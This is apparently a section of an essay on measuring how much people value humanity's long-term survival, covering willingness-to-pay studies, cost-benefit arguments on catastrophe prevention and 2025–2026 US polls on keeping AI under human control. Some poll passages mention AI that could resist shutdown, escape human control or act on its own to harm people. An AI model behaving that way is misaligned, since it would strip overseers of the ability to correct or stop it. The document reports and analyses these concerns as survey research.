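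People can also become more supportive after hearing a case for action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, agreement that reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to attend, and they gave their second answers soon after hearing Soares's arguments. They also didn't have to rank AI risk against healthcare or other priorities, so the result doesn't show that they became willing to give up more to reduce it.

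The arithmetic lesson taught people a method but gave them no new reason to think extinction likely or preventable, whereas the Harvard talk was about a particular danger and what makes it serious. That difference may matter. A better test of whether priorities are fixed would give people evidence about a specific risk and a specific programme for reducing it, then ask them to choose between funding that programme and funding a hospital.

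## What do people give up for the far future when it costs them something?

Between 2009 and 2011, interviewers asked 109,513 people in 34 European countries whether reforms should benefit future generations even if this means making some sacrifices now. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, report that more than 70% agreed in most countries, and a majority agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48% did. But the interviewers didn't name a sacrifice, so someone thinking of a tax on oil companies could agree and still vote against paying more for petrol.

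### Why prices measure strength better than ratings

If Ruth pays $100 towards preventing extinction, she gives up whatever else she would have bought with it. If that was a weekend visit to her sons, her choice shows that she wants the prevention more than the visit, which we couldn't learn from a rating from 1 to 7. Payments are also measured in a common unit, and asking for a share of income instead of a sum makes it easier to compare the sacrifices of rich and poor people.

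A costly choice can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Someone may want humanity to survive more than almost anything and still give nothing, because their $100 would make no noticeable difference. They might gladly pay $1,000 in a tax that everyone paid. The ideal evidence would therefore be a vote on a real tax to prevent extinction, but nobody has held one. Researchers have to rely on hypothetical payments, which probably overstate how much people care, and small individual gifts, which may understate it.

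### Paying for things one will never use

Economists have long tried to measure how much people value things they will never use. Someone in Ohio may value wilderness in Alaska that she will never visit, and economists call this existence value. They can't infer it from what she buys, so they use contingent valuation, a type of survey that describes a good and asks people the most money they would give up for it, which is called their willingness to pay.

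Steinke and Trautmann (2021), in *Preferences for the Far Future*, cite a review of such surveys on endangered species. Households' average willingness to pay ranged from $6 a year for the striped shiner, a small fish, to $95 for the northern spotted owl and its habitat. American courts have taken existence value seriously too. In 1989 a court of appeals struck down a government method of assessing environmental damage because it left out the existence value of pristine wilderness, as Shulman and Thornley recount in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

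Humanity's survival after a person's own death is the same kind of good, because that person won't be alive to use it. If contingent valuation works for owls, it could in principle work for humanity's survival too, but the method has two well-known faults.

People overstate what they would pay. In the early 1990s, the economists Seip and Strand asked Norwegians whether they would pay the membership fee of an environmental organization. When those who had said yes later got the chance to join, fewer than one in ten did. Saying yes to an interviewer lets people express support for nature without paying, and some may sincerely intend to pay but change their minds when the fee is due. Estimates for climate payments also vary widely. Steinke and Trautmann cite a survey of air passengers with an average of €25 per ton of CO2, and a study using real emission certificates in which the average was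 €6.30 and the median €0.30. Some of that gap may instead reflect doubt that buying a certificate would reduce emissions.

The amount people say they would pay also barely rises with the size of the good. In an American study from the same period, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Later studies have often found that people pay more for larger goods, but the increase is usually far less than proportional.

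This insensitivity to scale, or scope insensitivity, would be a serious problem in a survey about extinction. Suppose Ruth says she would pay $80 a year to prevent human extinction. If she would also pay $80 to prevent a disaster that kills a million people, her answer probably expresses a general wish to support good causes rather than the value she places on humanity's future.

### Subtracting self-interest

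Even people who decide honestly and carefully how much to pay to prevent extinction may be paying mainly for their own survival, because extinction would kill them too. To estimate how much of the payment is for that, we need to know what people pay for safety in general.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

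Suppose a programme would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per statistical life, the reduction in Ruth's own risk of dying is worth $100 to her. If she would pay $120, at most $20 is for anything beyond her own survival. Some of that $20 is presumably for her sons, and some may be for the billions of strangers who would die with them. Only the rest could reflect concern for humanity's future.

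The result of the subtraction depends heavily on the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. On the main figure, the improvement in Ruth's own chance of survival would be worth $118 to her, with a range from about $70 to $165. Her $120 could therefore include about $50 of wider concern on the lowest figure, $2 on the main figure, and none on the highest.

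Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, provide the basis for a better method. In their model, a person faces a yearly risk *m* of dying individually and a yearly risk *M* of dying because humanity goes extinct. Her chance of being alive after *t* years is

(1 − *m*)<sup>*t*</sup> × (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The two risks enter the formula in the same way, so a purely selfish person would be indifferent between dying in an accident and dying in an extinction. Researchers could use this by asking one group what they would pay to reduce their own risk of a fatal accident by 1 in 100,000, and another group what they would pay to reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount. Any difference would have to come from something other than selfishness, and researchers wouldn't need to assume a value of a statistical life. A third group could be asked what they would pay for the same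 reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, including everyone they know, but from which humanity recovers. If people would pay substantially more to prevent extinction than to prevent this catastrophe, that would show concern for humanity. The main obstacle is again insensitivity to scale, since people who barely distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000 may not distinguish 99% of humanity from all of it.

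A low willingness to pay may also partly reflect pessimism. Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion, based on a model, is that someone who comes to believe extinction is likely becomes more impatient and less willing to invest, even in prevention, because she expects to have less time to enjoy the benefits.

### How much prevention self-interest can justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They start with published estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten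 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package that includes better protective equipment and vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each of 330 million Americans would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

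At the low value of $7 million per life, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and that share alone is more than the cost.

The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by at least 1 in 1,000. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar, but they don't derive it from data. If the true reduction were 1 in 2,000, the benefit under their cautious assumptions would fall to $323 billion and the package would no longer cover its cost. But those assumptions are very cautious. With the Department of Transportation's main figure and a 3% discount rate, a reduction of 1 in 4,000 would be enough for the package to pay for itself. I think their conclusion is probably right.

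Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar result for AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In most of his model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest heavily but notes that Jones doesn't specify who would spend the money.

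These calculations estimate what people would pay if they valued protection from catastrophe as they value protection from ordinary accidents, but no one asked people what they would pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also relies on a calculation, and finds a "willingness to pay" of at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure comes from an economic model with an imaginary planner, so it is not evidence of how much actual people care.

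The self-interest argument makes much of the dispute about catastrophe policy less urgent for a preference-based individualist, because on that view the government should fund the package whether or not people care about humanity. But a large vote for the package would be poor evidence that people do care, since someone who cared only about living to 90 would also have reason to vote for it.

### Goods that mainly help the far future

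Self-interest can't justify everything that would help humanity survive. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for goods that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. It would save only a tiny share of the people now alive, so it would be foolish to pay for one as life insurance.

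Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such goods to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral commitment. They note this fits an unrestricted preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which is very close to preference-based individualism. Under their proposal, governments would put a monetary value on Ruth's wish and include it in the same accounts as the price of a hospital.

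The US Environmental Protection Agency has raised an objection similar to Dworkin's complaint about double counting. If Ruth cares about her neighbours, she is glad when a policy benefits them and sorry when they have to pay for it. Counting only her gladness would overstate the policy's value, but if both are counted, they could cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build, so Ruth has no sorrow on their behalf to offset her gladness. I find this convincing unless the future people's own interests are counted as well.

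Even tiny payments would add up in a country of 330 million people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley use the $5 as an illustration and don't claim to have measured it, but even fifty cents each would raise $165 million. So Lukas may be right that desires about remote events are weak, but that doesn't make them negligible across the whole population.

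Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermist arguments will raise the amount people are willing to pay. They cite Schubert and colleagues' finding that reminding people of long-term consequences greatly increased the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But that judgment cost respondents nothing, so it gives little idea of how much more they would pay.

### A tenth of income for decades or centuries

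The most direct measurement of willingness to pay for distant benefits is about the environment. In November 2020, Steinke and Trautmann asked 1,201 people, recruited through Prolific, what share of their net income they would give up to keep the environment stable. Some read that this would keep it stable for the next few decades, within their own lifetime. Others read that the stability would last for the next few centuries and that many of the benefits would come after their death. The researchers also varied whether everyone had committed to paying the same share or participants didn't know what others would pay.

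| | Next few decades | Next few centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same share | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Others' payments are unknown | 8.2% | 8.4% |

If we take these averages literally, people would give up as much for an environment they will mostly never see as for one they will live in. Steinke and Trautmann conclude that people value the environment's distant future for its own sake.

Another explanation is that participants paid little attention to the length of time, as the people in the bird study paid little attention to the number of birds. The same survey provides some evidence for this. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they cared about the environment over three periods, and the average fell from 4.50 for the near future to 4.16 for a few centuries from now. Each person rated all three periods but gave a price for only one. As on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale,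 the decline seems to depend on people being able to compare the far future with something nearer.

The 10% figure may also be an artefact of the method. The first question was always whether participants would give up 10% of their income, and later questions moved up or down from there. People often stay close to the first number they see. Starting half of the participants at 1% would be an easy way to test how much the starting point matters. The questions also didn't say how many years participants would have to pay.

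When participants didn't know what others would pay, they said they would give up 8.3% of their income on average but expected other people to give up 4.7%. More than half said they would give more than they expected others to. The two averages can't both be right, so participants either underestimated other people's generosity or overstated their own. If they overstated their own, 4.7% may be closer to what people would actually give.

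Parents offered less than people without children, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers suggest that parents may prefer to save money for their own children. Love for family can therefore either increase or reduce what people pay for the distant future, which makes it even harder to subtract the effect of family motives from a total.

### Donations to people 200 years from now

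Donation experiments involve small amounts of real money. Coleman and DeSteno (2024) found in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* that people feel less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even though they expect both to feel the same pain. The researchers then tested whether this affects giving.

In that experiment, 2,448 participants could donate any part of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution. Half read that donations help people with respiratory illnesses today, and the other half read that donations help people with such illnesses 200 years from now. The average gift was $10.50 for people today and $9.89 for people in 200 years, a statistically significant difference of only 6%.

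Giving away half of the money to help people in the 23rd century may be less generous than it seems, because Coleman and DeSteno paid out the choices of only five participants, chosen at random. Each participant had about a 1 in 490 chance of being chosen, so a $10 gift cost an expected 2 cents. Economists often use such lotteries, and participants who imagined winning had reason to answer honestly, but those who assumed they wouldn't win could promise money without expecting to lose any.

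People may also have been paying for the pleasure of giving. *Intertemporal Altruism* (2021) distinguishes this pleasure from the satisfaction that depends on what eventually happens to others. Someone who gives for the pleasure of giving gets it on the day she donates, whether the air becomes cleaner next year or in 200 years. This could explain why the date made so little difference. A preference-based individualist should be interested mainly in giving motivated by the outcome, because only a preference about the outcome can remain unsatisfied after the donor has died.

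Coleman and DeSteno attribute the smaller gifts to weaker empathy. But participants reported their empathy only after deciding how much to give, so some may have described their feelings to match the decision. In another experiment, participants spent 30 seconds vividly imagining a sick woman 200 years from now, and their empathy rose to about the level for someone suffering today. The researchers didn't test whether this exercise also raised donations.

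People were less generous to the future when they had to choose between helping people now and helping more people later, a choice the donors did not face. Before the donation experiment, the researchers asked 672 other people whether, hypothetically, they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average was 3.20, so people leaned towards the three. Some may have expected medicine to have solved the problem by then.

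As with Ruth's wish about nuclear waste, a donor could want future people to breathe easily without wanting humanity to continue.

### Dividing resources between generations

In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) gave 1,615 Swedish adults an "intergenerational dilemma". Participants first read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years, then divided a fixed amount of imaginary resources between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500.

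On average, people living today got the largest share, and each later generation got less than the one before. In the best-fitting model, people favour the present over every future generation and also care gradually less about more distant generations. This model fitted only slightly better than one with a steady percentage decline, so the result is weak evidence for a special preference for the present.

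Participants gave up nothing, since the resources were imaginary. Agneman and colleagues explain that transferring real money to people in 2500 would be difficult, and they cite studies in which adding real money hardly changed how people treated those outside their own circle. Those studies suggest that imaginary choices are a reasonable guide to how people divide money they are given, but they don't show how much of their own money people would give up.

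The second part of the study was more realistic. Participants rated their support for policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothes more expensive, and the researchers calculated each participant's extra costs from their existing spending. Those who had faced the dilemma beforehand rated their support about 0.4 points higher on a 10-point scale. The effect appeared whether the price increases were small, medium or large.

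Participants didn't have to pay the higher prices, but they at least knew what they would be agreeing to. Much of the rise may come from the estimate of their own descendants, which appeals to family. The researchers can't separate its effect from the effect of dividing the resources, because everyone in the first group did both.

### Can an intervention make people give more?

Syropoulos and colleagues tested whether they could increase generosity towards the future. They randomly assigned 3,175 Americans to one of five tasks or to a control group that wrote about its morning and evening routine. Participants then decided how much of a $10 prize they would give to Trees for the Future, a tree-planting charity, if they won. One participant would receive the prize.

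| Task | Sense of responsibility to future generations (1–7) | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 5.17 | $3.31 |
| Write a letter to someone who will be 28 in 2050 | +0.37 | +$0.49 |
| Write about sacrifices made by past generations | +0.29 | +$0.16 |
| Write about the legacy one wants to leave | +0.27 | +$0.26 |
| Watch a video about preserving the Grand Canyon | +0.19 | +$0.23 |
| Read an excerpt from a book on longtermism | +0.18 | +$0.14 |

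All five tasks reliably increased how much responsibility people said they felt to future generations, but only the letter reliably increased donations. The ratings alone would not have shown this difference. The other four tasks may have had small effects on donations that the experiment couldn't detect, since average donations rose with every task.

The result for the letter is fragile. Making five comparisons raises the chance of finding an effect by luck, and a common correction for this would lower the threshold for significance to 0.01, just below the letter's *p*-value of 0.012. The letter group was also the smallest, with 478 people compared with 552 in the control group. If some people quit because they didn't want to write to a stranger, those who stayed may have been more generous to begin with. And the recipient, aged 28 in 2050, would be a contemporary of many participants, so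 the result is little evidence of concern for people centuries away.

*It's Only a Matter of Time*, an earlier series of experiments relevant to the legacy task, proposed that thinking about death makes people more generous to future others because they want to have a lasting impact. This motive is partly a wish about oneself, so it would count even under Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life. But being fondly remembered for a century or two could satisfy it.

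### The missing survey

No published survey seems to have asked people for the most they would personally pay to reduce the risk of human extinction or an AI catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues found that people want society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but this doesn't show how much they would give up themselves. Many people also say they prefer safer AI to faster progress, but they usually aren't told what they would lose from the delay. The evidence on how much people would sacrifice for humanity's survival is very thin, and most of it comes from studies of trees, clean air and the climate.

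Researchers could help fill this gap by asking people what yearly tax they would accept, if everyone else paid too, to build a refuge for 10,000 people that would allow humanity to recover from an otherwise fatal catastrophe. The researchers would make clear that neither the respondent nor anyone she knows would get a place, so Ruth's answer would not include what she would pay for her own survival or her sons'.

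To check that people were paying attention, the researchers could vary the refuge's stated chance of success. People told that recovery has a 50% chance should offer much more than people told it has a 5% chance. If both groups offered $20, the amount would not reflect the odds, which is the same kind of problem as with the $80 for birds.

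## How many people want AI kept under human control?

Roughly four in five Americans think the US government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. The best evidence is a September 2026 survey of a probability sample of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports this result. The Associated Press adds in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that these people rated the goal "extremely" or "very" important.

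Other pollsters have asked about particular kinds of control. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours safety rules for AI, asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements, whose wording appears in its *AI Toplines* (2026). In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival and safety standards.

Pollsters have also surveyed people about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) from the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The firm polled voters again a year later, and Mousicos (2026) reports on that poll in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The news site Common Dreams covered a poll by Data for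 Progress, a progressive firm, about a bill to ban superintelligence.

In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's exact words.

| Pollster and date | Respondents | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability sample | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
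| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| Same poll | Same | "There is a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI, and Congress "should ensure this risk is addressed" | 84% agree, 7% disagree |
| Same poll | Same | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before they "can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
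| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30, 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |
| Same poll | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, contacted by text message and online panel | How should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable |
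| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do you oppose companies building superintelligence? | 58% oppose |

### What people are agreeing to

The 86% who want an off switch may not agree on what it is. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that researchers could use the term to mean restricting access to the specialized chips that AI needs, withdrawing or limiting a running model, or cutting a data centre's power. The institute didn't ask respondents which one they had in mind. Researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, so nobody can yet supply a *guaranteed* off switch. The statement also didn't mention any downside, so it's hard to see why anyone would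 disagree with it.

Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, as its respondents supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans would probably welcome slower development. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. To find out how much people would give up for control, a pollster would have to name something people want from AI, such as new medicines.

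In a 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against developing it. Two-thirds (67%) thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 58% said the same of ending disease, aging and death. About two-thirds also accepted each of the main reasons against, including the danger that AI would become impossible to control. Of all respondents, 64% wanted companies either never to develop it or to wait until they had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. So a majority held this view even after considering the benefits they might lose, although they didn't have to give up anything themselves.

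"Human control" can also mean control over everyday uses of AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI have the last word on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% didn't want AI involved at all. Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether Americans think they have control over AI in their own lives. Someone could have full control in both these senses while a few governments were about to lose control of their most powerful AI systems. Humanity could also be firmly in charge of AI while a computer rejected someone's loan application. AP-NORC's respondents may have been thinking of everyday control or of humanity's control over AI, so we can't tell from their answers how many were concerned for humanity.

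### Who should be in control?

Most people who want humans to control AI don't trust those who control it now. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. An off switch would help much less against people misusing AI, because they wouldn't want to turn it off.

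Many people don't trust politicians to handle AI well either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The most popular answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, and AI companies came fourth.

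Support for human control is hard for a preference-based individualist to count because people may care which humans are in control. Suppose one company builds a superintelligence that obeys its chief executive perfectly. Humans would be in control, but many of the people who told AP-NORC that human control was important would strongly object. They probably want control by institutions they consider legitimate, and a poll that asks only about "human control" can't show how many of them would prefer no superintelligence to one controlled by the wrong people.

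### How many would forbid superintelligence?

Far fewer people want to rule out superintelligence permanently than want to keep it under control. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 30% said companies should never develop superhuman AI. Another 34% or so would accept it once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

People also tend to choose a milder policy when pollsters offer one. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on building more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but want development to slow down rather than stop.

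The 68% support for the bill in the Data for Progress poll may not contradict these results, because the question combined two measures. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Someone who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban could still have said yes. Common Dreams also describes the banned systems as able to both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A person could support banning such systems but welcome a superintelligence that could be shut down.

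Bryson Gillette's 2026 question is easier to interpret. It defined superintelligence as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, including science, strategy and persuasion, and 58% opposed companies building it. Some of them must still object only for now, or only to companies building it. In the same poll, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system. Opposition might fall considerably if developers could convince people that humans would keep more control than that.

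### How strongly do people want control?

In the AP-NORC poll, human control ranked well above two of the main arguments for building AI quickly. Only about half of respondents gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

But about as many people, eight in ten, gave protecting workers the same rating. At least 60% must have put both in the top two categories, and their answers don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the robots in *Terminator*.

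The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that when voters have to choose which worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. The foundation doesn't give percentages, so the gap could be small. The question also asked about worry, so people may have chosen the outcome they thought more likely rather than the one they thought worse.

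The same difficulty affects Quinnipiac's result on human survival. Its respondents were reacting to the idea that AI could "potentially" threaten humanity, and 35% were only "somewhat" concerned. The 38% who were "very concerned" better indicate how many Americans feel strongly. AI is also only one of the dangers people think about. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans could pick up to three threats as most likely to cause human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, more than any other threat.

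### Does the issue decide votes?

Concern about AI seems to have had little effect on which issues voters considered most important. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not name it as a top issue. About 2% thought so and did name it. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The percentages are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or could vanish. Either way, expecting AI to wipe out humanity hardly seems to change how people rank it as a political issue.

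The claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Each person could name only two issues, and someone struggling with rent and medical bills may have ranked AI third. Voters who trust neither party to handle AI also have little reason to choose a candidate based on it. And some of the 27% may have said "likely" without really believing that humanity is about to end. This last explanation is the worst for a preference-based individualist who wants to rely on polls, because it implies that people's answers about humanity's fate can mean almost nothing.

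Jain thinks opinion could shift quickly once AI causes visible harm, and compares the issue with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison may be a good one, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. But Jain admits that nobody yet knows the political consequences.

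AI has already played a part in some election campaigns, mainly because of data centres. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about them, and he also wants to pause the development of AI models. His supporters may have been voting against noisy data centres nearby rather than against superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 1,320 adults and found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area, including 44% who strongly opposed them.

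### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans give almost the same answers about human control. They differ more about how fast AI is developing and whether the government is doing enough.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Congress should address loss of control (same poll) | 87% | 82% | 82% |
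| No smarter-than-human AI before developers can demonstrate control (same poll) | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Data for Progress) | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | – | 54% |

AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to human control, so the agreement isn't limited to the AI Policy Institute's panel. The 22-point gap on regulation is probably related to which party is in power. Annenberg asked about what the government *has done*, and a Republican who wants stricter rules may be reluctant to criticize President Trump's administration.

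The evidence on age is inconsistent. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The younger group was also less likely to want an off switch, although 74% still did. But among Annenberg's respondents, 47% of those under 30 expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had become less positive that year, especially among young adults.

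Recruitment may explain part of this. In YouGov (2026), which used an opt-in panel, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. In AP-NORC's probability sample, people under 30 expressed more concern than people 60 and over. Young people who volunteer for online surveys may like technology more than other young people do. The generations may also worry about different things. Annenberg's youngest respondents were especially likely to expect AI to harm employment (69%, against 50% of the oldest group) and the environment (67% against 35%), neither of which has much to do with losing control of AI.

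Women are substantially more cautious about AI than men, but most men also want limits. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, women made up 55% of those who wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was safe, or never, and men made up 66% of those who were content for development to continue as it was. If half of the respondents were women, about 70% of women and 58% of men were in the first group.

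### Do campaigners' polls differ from independent ones?

Some of the organizations behind these polls want the public to support limits on AI. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". A sponsor can affect the results by choosing the questions and the background information, or by publishing only the polls it likes.

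Who sponsors a poll seems to make little difference to its results on the general question of human control. AP-NORC, which has no campaign to promote, reports a figure of about 80%, close to the AI Policy Institute's 82% to 86%. Both roughly agree with Annenberg's finding that 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute deserves some credit for publishing its full questionnaire and for reporting that voters prefer safety standards to a ban.

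Independent evidence that people want to stop AI development is weaker than the evidence that they want human control. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe, roughly twice the 30% who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow development instead, which probably explains much of the difference. The estimates that 58% oppose building superintelligence and 68% would ban it come from a communications firm and a progressive pollster, so they need independent confirmation much more than the finding that people want human control does.

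### Other countries

All these polls sampled Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Under preference-based individualism, everyone's wishes count equally wherever they live, so even a unanimous American answer would account for only a small part of the total. The polls don't show how many people in Britain, the European Union, China and lower-income countries want the same limits.

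Views on human control of AI may differ between countries. Someone who can't afford a doctor has more to gain from a capable medical AI than most Americans do, and might accept more risk to get one sooner. People outside the United States may also care more about whether anyone in their own country can switch off a powerful system than about whether an American company or the US government can. Coleman and colleagues found similar views of extinction in China and the United States, but that question wasn't about control. A useful international survey would ask probability samples in several countries whether they agree with the same statement about smarter-than-human AI, and who should be able to switch it off.

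## Do people want control for its own sake or as protection against harm?

Suppose Ruth told a pollster in 2026 that AI should stay under human control. By 2045, an AI system runs every country's courts, hospitals and economy well. Nobody is poorer or in more danger than before, but people can no longer overrule the system or switch it off. Has Ruth lost anything?

If Ruth wanted human control only because she feared what an uncontrolled AI would do, she has lost nothing, because she is safe. If she wanted humans to be in charge for its own sake, she hasn't got what she wanted, however well the AI governs. Four in five Americans want human control of AI, and that preference could count heavily against a future governed well by AI, or hardly at all, depending on why they hold it.

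Researchers can test this by removing the safety reason for human control and seeing whether people still prefer it. They might tell respondents that an AI decides exactly as well as a person and ask who should decide. If they say the AI decides better, they also learn something about how strong the preference is, because anyone who still picks the human is accepting worse decisions. The test works only if respondents believe the premise. Someone who is told that an AI is safe but doubts it will still pick the human for protection, and she will look like someone who values control for its own sake.

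### The medical-scan question

The Quinnipiac University Poll came close to this test in March 2026, when it asked a probability sample of 1,397 American adults whose reading of a medical scan they would want "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human". Most (81%) chose "a combination of both", while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose to rely "solely on information provided by AI".

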